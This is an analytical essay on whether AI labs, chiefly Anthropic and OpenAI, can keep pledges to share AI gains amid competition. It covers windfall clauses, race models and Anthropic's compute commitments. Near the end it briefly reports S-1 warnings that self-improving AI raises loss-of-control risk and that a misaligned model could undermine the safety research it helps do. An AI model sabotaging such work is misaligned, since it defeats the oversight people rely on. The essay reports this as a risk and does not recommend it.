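Anthropic also says it tries to influence what employers do with Claude. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the company "always does as much as it can" to help customers find new uses and sources of revenue, so they can do more with their existing workforce rather than only cutting costs. According to the framework, Anthropic offers business customers training and ways to measure their staff's growing skill with AI. It also advises companies to decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up.

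This approach avoids the main weakness of the shorter week. The firm that keeps all 100 people and processes 12,500 invoices has the same labour cost per invoice as the firm that cut its staff, so neither can easily undercut the other. However, the approach depends on demand for the extra work. If every firm became 25% more productive and the market grew by only 10%, then regardless of how good Anthropic's advice was, the industry would need about 12% fewer workers.

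Amodei gave no figures to support his claim. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with companies that use Claude, which reported few layoffs but less hiring. That partly fits his claim, but the companies might have done the same without any advice. A better test would compare employment at customers that received Anthropic's training with employment at similar customers that didn't. Anthropic is well placed to help run this test because it knows who its customers are.

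There are some reasons to doubt that employers would cut hours rather than jobs. In a text quoted by American Compass, Anthropic wrote that users were increasingly delegating whole tasks to Claude and collaborating with it less, and that it expected this trend to accelerate. That would make cutting jobs easier. According to TechSpot, the company has also said that Claude can work independently on some tasks for seven hours, nearly a full working day. An employer could easily see that as a way to save a salary.

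Steering customers towards growth probably costs Anthropic little, since a company that uses AI to expand is likely to use at least as much AI as one that cuts staff. Refusing to serve companies that plan to cut jobs would cost a lot more, and Amodei didn't promise that. Anthropic accepts that voluntary action "isn’t a substitute" for government rules that hold every company to the same standard (Anthropic).

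### Working hours and hiring at the labs

The labs could try shorter hours with their own staff without waiting for Congress or their customers, but as far as the public record shows, no frontier lab has done so. In August 2026, the BBC reported on long hours at several labs. A former OpenAI employee said the company had not tried a four-day week during their time there, and described crisis meetings, weekend work and "super cut-throat" performance reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment, according to TechSpot.

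This former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours a week, more than twice what OpenAI suggests for others, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026). But they left in 2025, before OpenAI published its proposal, so their account isn't evidence that the company ignored its own advice. It is also only one person's experience, although workers at other large technology companies described similar or longer hours. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*, reported that some AI start-ups expected staff to work 12 hours a day, six days a week.

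The labs seem to have used AI mainly to produce more. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and TweakTown reports that expectations of them rose too. If merged code were all that mattered, an engineer could now do a 40-hour week's work from 2024 in five hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*).

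Competition is a plausible reason for the long hours at AI labs. TechSpot attributes the workload partly to the pace of the AI race, in which companies are improving models, building computing infrastructure and adding features at once. A lab that gave its researchers Fridays off might release its next model after its rivals. But many employees own shares that could make them rich, which gives them a personal reason to work long hours, and people who enjoy this kind of work are more likely to apply for it.

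OpenAI could test the shorter week among its payroll or customer-support staff, even if it argues that it proposed the policy for jobs in which AI reduces routine work and that frontier research isn't one of them. If it put 200 of these staff on a 32-hour week for six months and they became no more productive, it could maintain output by hiring 50 temporary staff. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost $3.75 million over the six months, a trivial amount for a company valued at $852 billion. Competition may explain why OpenAI's researchers don't work 32 hours, but it doesn't explain well why the company hasn't run even a small pilot.

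The AI companies also show little sign of restraint in their hiring and layoffs. Meta cut about 10% of its staff in 2026 and moved others into AI teams, which employees called being "drafted". One former employee told the BBC that anyone who refused had to quit. Some of these teams were building tools to measure how well AI models could replicate human tasks.

Anthropic advises other companies to redesign early-career jobs around AI, but junior positions make up a shrinking share of its own technical hiring. It deserves some credit for publishing that finding. Its $150 million fellowship programme will support people early in their careers, but is meant to bring AI's benefits to communities across the United States rather than restore junior jobs at Anthropic.

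## The argument that competition prevents these plans from being carried out

The argument that competition holds back the labs' plans, from shorter hours to shared profits, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Carrying out a plan costs a lab money or speed when the plan falls due.
2. A lab that pays this cost alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. Labs can't bind themselves or one another to pay.
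4. Labs therefore carry out only the cheap parts of their plans.

If the premises are true, the conclusion holds even if nobody is greedy or dishonest and the labs' leaders sincerely want to share.

### Two labs and a public fund

Suppose two labs each earn $50 billion a year and can give $10 billion to a public fund or keep it. A lab that gives alone also loses $10 billion of business to its rival, which can spend more on research and charge less. Both labs' leaders would like the fund to exist, partly because it makes a political backlash against AI less likely. Suppose also that each gift is worth $8 billion to each lab, whichever of them makes it. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

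| | Lab B gives | Lab B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A gives | A: 56, B: 56 | A: 38, B: 68 |
| Lab A keeps | A: 68, B: 38 | A: 50, B: 50 |

Whatever B does, A ends up with 12 more if it keeps its money. The same is true for B, so both keep their money and each ends up with 50, although each would have had 56 if both had given. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs' reluctance to slow AI development alone.

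The result depends on the numbers. If giving brought a lab some private benefit worth more than 12, such as easier hiring, it would give whatever its rival did. If each gift were worth only 3 to each lab instead of 8, each would end up with 46 if both gave. Both would then prefer that neither gave, and there would be no dilemma.

Two labs that want to share their money but are held back by competition look the same from the outside as two labs that don't want to share, because both pairs keep their money. If a law made both labs in each pair pay, the labs held back by competition would gain, going from 50 to 56, while the unwilling labs would drop from 50 to 46 and oppose the law.

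### The race model

The payoff table leaves out how many labs there are and how close they are to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both, though its teams sacrifice safety rather than money.

1. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, q, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus q. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
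3. The winner's AI works with probability q. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The "enmity", e, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by overtaking it.

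In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 40%. If e were 1, the same lead would give a safety level of only 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to capabilities between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
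|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind can see how little safety it would have to give up to win. However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and differ widely in capability, because the leading team is then more likely to be strong enough to take precautions and still win.

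### What changes when the sacrifice is profit

In the safety race, teams usually take some precautions out of self-interest, because a disaster would ruin the winner too. A lab that keeps all its profit faces no such penalty, so a race over profit should lead to no sharing at all unless the labs' leaders value giving or fear a backlash.

Timing makes this argument weaker for sharing profit than for taking precautions. A team has to take precautions before it finishes its AI, but a lab shares its profit only after earning it. A promise to give away part of a future windfall need not take any time from research. It slows the lab only indirectly, for instance if investors who expect a smaller return provide less money now, or if researchers paid in shares work elsewhere.

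The promise can even make the race safer if all the labs make it together. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the promise proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues to the race model. The winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a team, because part of the prize goes to something it may also value. Teams rate these donations on a scale, d, from 0 (as good for the winner as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The value of success to the winner falls from 1 to 1 − τd, and enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

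If both teams in the two-team example promise half the prize and d is 0.3, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. The leader's advantage of 0.3 is then large enough for the leader to be completely safe.

| | No promise | Both promise half |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.6 | 1 |
| Chance of disaster | 40% | 0% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Other team's expected payoff | 0.3 | 0.6 |

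The leader is better off even after giving away half its prize, because it no longer runs a 40% risk of losing everything. Bova and colleagues found that labs generally have more to gain from such a clause when the race is more dangerous.

However, in this version the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so the result doesn't cover a lab that signs alone. It also assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. A leader that was already completely safe would only lose money, as would a lab that was wrong about its rivals' willingness to become safer. The result supports a joint promise but doesn't give any lab a reason to sign before the others.

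### What a promise costs investors

We can roughly estimate how much more a lab must earn if it gives away part of its profit before its rivals do. If the lab earns a profit P and gives away a share s of it, its investors receive (1 − s)P. A rival that earns Q and gives nothing away pays its investors Q. To match that, the lab needs (1 − s)P = Q, so it must earn P = Q / (1 − s), which is 1 / (1 − s) times its rival's profit.

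The lab must earn about 5% more if s is 0.05, twice as much if s is 0.5, and ten times as much if s is 0.9. If profits grow by 50% a year, giving away 5% sets the investors back by less than seven weeks, while giving away half sets them back by about 20 months.

The same formula applies to raising money. Investors who would pay $100 for a share in the rival should pay about $95 for an equivalent share in a lab that gives away 5%. To raise $10 billion, the lab would have to sell about 105 million shares instead of 100 million.

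Some promises apply only if the lab does extremely well. For these, s is the share of investors' expected return that the promise removes. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of making 20 times her money, a 1% chance of making 500 times, and an 89% chance of getting nothing. Her expected return is 7 times her money. A cap of 100 times reduces this to 3, removing 57% of it. If she saw no chance of making 500 times her money, the same cap would cost her nothing. The same promise can therefore become much more expensive just because investors start to believe in the windfall.

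The table ranks several commitments by competitive cost, meaning what a lab loses in capital, speed, talent or price when its rivals don't make the same commitment. It covers only the cost to investors.

| What one lab does alone | Share of profit or value given up (s) | Profit needed to match a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Founders give away their own shares | 0% | 1.00 times |
| Windfall Clause, while a windfall is very unlikely | Close to 0% | About 1.00 times |
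| $200 million for research, at a company worth $1.5 trillion | 0.01% | 1.0001 times |
| 5% of its shares | 5% | 1.05 times |
| Windfall Clause, once profit reaches $5 trillion | 10% | 1.11 times |
| 3% of revenue, if profit is 10% of revenue | 30% | 1.43 times |
| Half of its shares | 50% | 2.00 times |

The promise of 3% of revenue can cost a lab far more than the promise of 5% of profit, because the lab owes it whether or not it makes a profit. If the lab's profit margin were 3%, the payment would take all of its profit.

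The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would cost investors the same amount as in the last row, but it would harm a lab's competitive position much less, because the largest AI companies would all owe it. A lab would be at a disadvantage only against companies the bill doesn't cover, such as foreign ones.

The formula also leaves out speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down on its own. In such filings, companies list every danger they can think of, so the claim doesn't prove that a slower lab would lose. But if Anthropic believes it, a commitment that delayed its research by three months would worry the company much more than one that required it to give up 5% of its shares.

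### Does every plan cost the lab something?

The ranking shows that the first premise is true of only some plans. A founder who gives away shares becomes poorer, but the company's cash and number of shares don't change. The Anthropic co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth therefore involves a lot of money but costs the company almost nothing, so it isn't evidence that a lab can afford to be generous while competing.

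A contingent promise, such as the Windfall Clause, costs a lab little while the payment is unlikely and far away. In a longer 2020 report on the clause, O'Keefe and colleagues added that some benefits begin immediately. Suppose a promise brings a lab $10 million a year in goodwill for ten years and costs $100 million in year 20. If the lab discounts future money at 10% a year, the promise looks profitable, because the goodwill is worth about $61 million today and the payment costs only about $15 million.

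It looks much worse in year 20, when the lab has already enjoyed the goodwill and has only the bill left.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that signing is evidence against a windfall, since directors who expected one should hesitate to give so much away. If they're right, the companies that sign most readily are those that least expect to pay. A promise from a company that thinks a windfall is unlikely is little evidence of its generosity. Early promises can still have value, though, because nobody can predict a windfall reliably.

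### Does a lone giver lose ground?

The most obvious way for a generous lab to lose ground is by putting off investors. In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that investors might prefer companies that hadn't signed the clause, and that this could make the more public-spirited companies less likely to win. They suggested that a company could pay what it owed in shares instead of cash, and give new investors a stronger claim on the windfall than donation recipients.

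In a forum discussion headed "The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms", a reader who had been an equity analyst for five years objected that whether a company pays in cash or shares makes no difference to investors, who care about the money they will eventually receive. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can sell $1 billion of new shares to pay it, and a company that owes shares can buy back the same number with cash.

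The analyst thought exempting new shares from the clause would solve the problem with investors but create a loophole. If a company signed when it had 80 shares and then sold 10 exempt shares, the most it could owe would fall from 50% of its profit to 44.4%. After several more rounds of funding and share awards to staff, the promise might cover about 1% of the company. Someone involved in the report replied that later feedback favoured having the company issue low-value shares, with the weakest claim on the company, when it signs. Those shares would be held in trust.

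I think the analyst is right on the main point, that a promise that takes a significant share of the profit must cost somebody that share. But the analyst also noticed that technology investors often ignore the dilution from paying staff in shares, and they may not mind a small gift either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation, yet the company's shares sold above the original price range even after it had set aside 5% for the public.

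Staff may respond in the opposite way to investors, by accepting lower pay to work at a lab that gives away some of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Reputation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the two groups probably differ in other ways, but a much smaller effect would be enough to cover the cost of the gift. If a lab has a profit of $10 billion and a wage bill of $10 billion, giving away 5% of the profit costs $500 million, and the lab would save the same amount if staff accepted 5% less pay.

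Political goodwill can also be worth paying for. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a company with a windfall shouldn't expect to keep it all, because mass unemployment and extreme wealth would create pressure to tax or nationalise the company. If a lab sees a 30% chance that the government will take half its shares, its investors face an expected loss of 15% of the company's value. A gift of 5% breaks even if it lowers the chance to 20%. If the original chance were 10%, the gift would have to remove the threat completely to break even.

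However, rivals would receive some of this goodwill. A fund that makes voters friendlier to the whole industry protects every lab, including those that gave nothing. The giver benefits most when people credit it specifically, as job applicants and customers do.

Competition for approval may already have led to one pledge. According to Associated Press' *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026), Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's announcement of its fund by recommending that the company give the shares directly to the public. About a day after the announcement, he promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, and wrote that it would be "the first of many". The promised shares are worth about $10.7 billion in total. Anthropic's announcement likely influenced him, given the timing and his reply.

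This is a counterexample to the idea that competition only pushes generosity down. But Musk gave no details of how he would carry out the promise, and it may cost him much less than $10.7 billion. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, estimated in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax by giving the shares through a charitable vehicle. Competition for approval rewards a large headline figure much more than it rewards enforceable terms.

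### Can labs bind themselves?

A lab can bind itself by signing a contract or by irrevocably transferring shares to an independent charity, so the premise that labs can't bind themselves is too strong. The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares in OpenAI outright.

Careful drafting can also close some obvious loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that the clause should cover a company's parent and subsidiaries, so that the company couldn't avoid paying by moving profit between them. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help much either, because the sale price would count as profit. If the AI were worth $3 trillion and the clause took two thirds of that, shareholders would keep $1 trillion. If the company instead sold the AI for $2 trillion, the clause would take two thirds of the price, and shareholders would keep only about $667 billion.

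Recipients would still find it difficult to enforce the agreement against one of the richest organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the company pay the recipients' legal fees and perhaps give them access to any AI that would help it in court. These measures would make a lawsuit fairer, but they wouldn't stop the recipients from agreeing to weaker terms, as OpenAI's non-profit did when it gave up its rights under the profit cap.

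Bova and colleagues were more optimistic that promises would last. In their model, labs that learn who is ahead usually still prefer the original clause to no clause, although the leader would like to weaken it. This result applies to a promise that binds every competitor and makes them all safer. OpenAI's cap bound only OpenAI, so dropping it didn't release any rival from a similar promise.

More accurately, labs can bind themselves but have little reason to do so alone, and even less as the windfall gets closer. Binding one another is harder, but the clause in the race model offers one method. Each lab signs a promise that takes effect only when all the others have signed. No lab then risks paying alone, but a single refusal prevents all the promises from taking effect.

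### Competition may leave no windfall

Competition could also defeat these plans without making any lab less generous. Suppose AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $4 in running costs, while a human bookkeeper costs $30. A lab with no competitors could charge just under $30 and earn nearly $26 in profit. If it had promised 5% of its profit to the public, the public would get about $1.30.

Now suppose several labs offer equally good bookkeeping. Each can win customers by charging a little less than the others, until the price is close to $4. The labs then make almost no profit, so a 5% share of it would be almost nothing. A profit cap would never take effect, and nobody would owe anything under the Windfall Clause. The $26 goes instead to the companies that buy the service or, if they compete too, to their own customers.

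General taxation would work better in this case, because a tax on all profits and spending could reach the gains wherever they ended up, while a claim on the labs would reach only what the labs had kept. Lower prices would help the bookkeeper a little as a customer, but they wouldn't replace her salary.

Prices probably can't stay at $4 indefinitely, because the labs also have to recover the cost of training their models. Some labs may go out of business, which would let the others charge more. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a few companies could end up dominating AI, since a model is expensive to build and cheap to copy, but they noted that economists disagree about this. Axios, however, reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with the leading labs. A lab that is a few months ahead has little time to earn a windfall before customers can get something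 similar for less.

The competition argument implies that the harder labs compete on price, the less the public loses when they drop their promises. If AI use grew enormously while every lab's profit stayed low, it would matter more whether governments taxed the companies and people who had gained than whether the labs kept their promises.

### Other explanations

Several other explanations could also account for labs carrying out only the cheap parts of their plans, but each would lead us to expect different additional evidence.

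| Main reason for inaction | What we would expect to see | What we would expect if competition were the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Labs resist costly sharing even when a rule would bind every rival | Labs welcome such a rule |
| Public relations | Promises come before share sales or after bad press, and their terms stay loose | Terms become firmer when rivals make the same promise |
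| The plans aren't due yet | Labs leave the terms alone and pay when the conditions arrive | Labs loosen the terms early, when they need capital |
| Only a state can do the job | Labs leave taxes and benefits to governments but do what is within their own power | Labs also avoid costly measures within their own power |

The public relations explanation has some support. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reports that the announcement came just before a record share sale and amid growing public hostility to AI. The terms were also loose. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace that charitable foundations have to give away 5% of their assets a year, whereas Anthropic's fund has no such minimum.

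The timing could be innocent, however, because a company can set aside shares more easily before it has thousands of new shareholders who might object, and investors need to know about the gift before they buy. The loose terms are better evidence than the date, and they will be stronger evidence if Anthropic still hasn't published firm ones a year after the sale.

Some spending also benefits the company directly. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 400 organisations hosting Anthropic's fellows would each receive a $10,000 grant and free credits to use Claude. The grants total at least $4 million and may do a lot of good, but the credits also introduce hundreds of organisations to Anthropic's product. A company would have a reason to run such a programme even without an interest in a post-labour economy.

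OpenAI removed its profit cap before the cap had cost investors anything. A company that was only waiting for the right conditions would have had no need to change the terms, so the simplest explanation for the lack of payments, that they aren't due yet, can't account for the cap's removal.

Many of the other plans have stalled because only a state can carry them out. A lab can't extend unemployment insurance or tax its competitors, and no lab could pay $425 billion a year to people without work. Even a lab with no rivals and very generous owners would have to leave these measures to governments, so we shouldn't count the lack of a national income scheme as a failure by OpenAI or Anthropic, or as evidence about competition. But a lab doesn't need a state to try a 32-hour week in its own offices or to give a charity an enforceable claim on its shares.

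Self-interest is the hardest explanation to separate from competition, since either would lead a lab to keep its money when it can. Google offers a partial test. Its parent company, Alphabet, is highly profitable and depends much less on outside investors than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it should be better able to afford a costly promise. Yet it has no publicly known plan to share the gains from DeepMind's work. If pressure to raise capital were the main obstacle, we would expect Alphabet to have done more than its poorer rivals, but it has done less. This doesn't prove greed, and it is evidence against only a simple version of the competition argument, because Alphabet still has to compete for staff and customers and its ordinary corporate form gives its directors less freedom to be generous.

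A law that applied to every American lab would better test whether competition is what prevents these plans from being carried out, because it would remove most of the disadvantage against rivals but not the plans' ordinary cost. OpenAI's reported idea of a 5% contribution from all the labs fits the competition argument, since it depended on rivals joining. But 5% is small, and a lab might support it to avoid the 50% in the Sanders bill. Support for a rate that seriously reduced its owners' wealth would be stronger evidence that competition had been the obstacle. A lab that opposed such a rate could still cite competition from foreign labs outside the law, but not from American ones.

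## The cost of computing power and the demands of investors

Labs compete largely by spending on compute. A better model usually takes more compute to train, and a lab has to order that compute years before it knows how many customers will pay for the result. It must pay for the compute from revenue or investors' money, and any cash it has promised to the public comes out of the same budget. Anthropic had to disclose this budget when it sold shares in November 2026, so its budget is much easier to study than OpenAI's.

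### What Anthropic has ordered

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due within 12 months, a total of $451.6 billion (including that amount) is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The table shows the largest agreements, using figures from Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) and, for the Broadcom leases, Parekh's *AI* (2026).

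| Supplier | Amount (billions) | Period | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for Google's chips | About $161 | Five-year leases | Not known |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
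| Microsoft | At least $44.9 | To May 2033 | A serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Its agreement with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business and a direct competitor, is looser, and either company can cancel it on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) warns that Anthropic could lose this capacity before the replacements arrive. It also counts $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or can be terminated, so Anthropic may never have to pay the full $900.9 billion.

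Ordering too little compute is also expensive. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said a shortage could send customers to competitors, while an excess could leave Anthropic without enough revenue to pay for it. He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. When demand exceeds what it has ordered, Anthropic buys short-term compute at higher prices. Cape Fear Advisors estimates the cost at $5 billion for one quarter.

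Serving existing customers accounted for roughly a quarter of the compute bill or less in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that it cost $2.4 billion, while compute for developing future models cost $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, because Zinner puts all compute and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. Even with that lower total, serving customers made up only about a quarter of the bill.

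A lab with no rivals would still need the compute its customers use, but it could spread its research over more years. Anthropic's research spending is therefore a rough upper limit on what it could save if competition eased. The real saving would be smaller, since Anthropic would want better models even without competitors.

### Why cash is harder to promise than shares

Suppose a lab is confident of at least $100 billion in revenue next year and has $20 billion of costs besides compute. It can safely order $80 billion of compute. If it has also promised $10 billion a year in cash to a public fund, it can safely order only $70 billion.

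In a good year, the lab would be short the other $10 billion of compute. Anthropic recently spent about 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the lab would give up around $20 billion of sales, and many of those customers would go to its rivals. The 1 / (1 − s) formula leaves out this cost because it covers only how investors and the public divide the profit.

Promising shares or a percentage of profit doesn't limit the lab in the same way, because it owes no cash in a bad year and can still order $80 billion of compute. This may be part of why Anthropic set aside shares for its public fund rather than promising a yearly payment.

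### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute costs. Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, that figure had fallen to 48 cents, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters it disclosed. It seems to have made an operating loss of about $570 million in the third quarter, judging from its losses for the half-year and for nine months. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half came mostly from an accounting rule that required it to record as a loss the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

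Anthropic's revenue is less secure than its spending commitments. About 80% of it comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The company told investors in the S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth to slow.

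The table shows our estimate of what would happen if Anthropic stopped growing. We assume that revenue stays at its third-quarter level, that costs other than compute stay at their second-quarter level, and that Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has already ordered. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and it expects about $117 billion from its share sale after fees.

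| October 2026 to December 2030, with no growth | Billions |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $286 |
| Commitments falling due | −$452 |
| Staff and other costs | −$86 |
| Shortfall | −$252 |
| Cash in June, plus money from the share sale | $249 |

Anthropic could just about pay its bills to the end of 2030, but it would then have almost no cash left and another $449 billion of commitments to meet. This estimate is slightly too pessimistic, because the company pays its staff partly in shares, which doesn't use cash. But if competition also forced it to cut prices by 30% and the lower prices brought no extra sales, it would run out of money with almost $90 billion still to pay.

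Anthropic's giving is tiny compared with the $70.7 billion due over 12 months, or about $194 million a day. The company doesn't appear to have published a yearly total for its giving, so this comparison uses individual sums.

| Anthropic's giving | Amount | Equivalent in compute commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits in the San Francisco area | $50 million | 6 hours |
| National fellowship programme | $150 million | 19 hours |
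| Economic research fund | $200 million | 1 day |
| Matching staff pledges in 2025, paid in shares | $541 million | 3 days |
| 4% of the Public Benefit Fund each year, if it paid that much | $2.8 billion | 2 weeks |

Anthropic may take several years to pay out the cash for the non-profits, fellowships and research, so the yearly amounts could be even smaller. A 30% price cut would cost it about $20 billion a year, seven times as much as a 4% payout from the fund. Anthropic can therefore probably afford to give more than it does now, but it couldn't pay for a post-labour economy on its own, since giving 17 million unemployed Americans $25,000 a year would cost more than six times its yearly revenue.

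### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Several companies that sell compute or chips to Anthropic also own part of it. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. According to Zinner, Google owned 13.4% of the company after the sale, and Amazon, which didn't take part in it, owned 14.6%.

Nearly half of the $26 billion private sale brought forward money that Anthropic might have received anyway, though Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to get it. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced its earlier financing commitment by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier promise.

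Anthropic's suppliers have offered it further financing that rewards growth. It can draw up to $10 billion more from Google, partly depending on whether it meets revenue targets, and up to $15 billion from Amazon as it reaches milestones for compute capacity. None of the known conditions concern what Anthropic does for the public.

A supplier has less reason to object to a gift of shares than to a gift that reduces Anthropic's orders. If Anthropic gave away $1 billion of profit, Google would bear $134 million of the cost through its stake. If Anthropic instead funded the gift by ordering $1 billion less compute from Google, Google would lose $300 million of profit at a 30% margin. The minimum payments already protect Google against most of this risk, and the new shares carry no general vote. Suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but, as Zinner notes, this doesn't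 show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

### What Anthropic told investors about its rivals and its mission

In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, "closing the loop" is both Anthropic's core business plan and its only way to keep up with rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future in which AI agents can build and train new models themselves. It also acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a related warning from the S-1 that Claude already does a growing part of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

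Anthropic is telling investors that it must pursue something it considers dangerous because others will if it doesn't. It would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

A lab that believes each generation of models helps to build the next has a reason to put off sharing its gains. On that view, a small lead this year could become a large one in three years, and money spent on research now is worth much more than the same money spent later. The lab may find this reason just as convincing next year, and every year after that while a rival is close behind.

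Anthropic is fairly cautious about profit on the front page of its S-1. It told investors that, besides their returns, it must weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A clerk who loses her job to Claude could reasonably claim to be materially affected. But a duty to balance these interests doesn't require Anthropic to put its mission before profit. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic does not fully maximise profits, though he thinks the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

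Anthropic also warns in the S-1 that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms such as job displacement appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. We should expect this of a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, but he has a point that the public has no equivalent document. He suggests that the company publish a second document about the costs its products could impose on the public.

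### OpenAI's bills and its delayed listing

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know much less about its finances. In his November 2025 post rejecting government guarantees, Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That figure is now a year old, and it isn't clear how much of the total OpenAI could cancel or postpone.

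Some suppliers of computing power have borrowed heavily to build for AI customers. Oracle, whose largest customers include OpenAI, borrowed $46 billion in the year to May 2026, while its operations brought in $32 billion, according to *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026). It was building capacity for contracts worth $638 billion. A lab that wanted to slow its spending would therefore face pressure from its suppliers' lenders as well as its own shareholders.

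OpenAI depends on outside capital to cover its costs. In August, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. By October, OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion from the investment firm Coatue and investors in the United Arab Emirates. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was asking for, and that sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing.

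OpenAI's $20 billion round was still open in December. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended the round, and links the difficulty to the standard set by Anthropic's filings. If that is right, Anthropic affected OpenAI's budget by publishing its accounts, because investors could now compare the two companies. OpenAI no longer caps its investors' profits, so a cap can't explain their reluctance. Dropping it may have made OpenAI more attractive, but it didn't make raising money easy.

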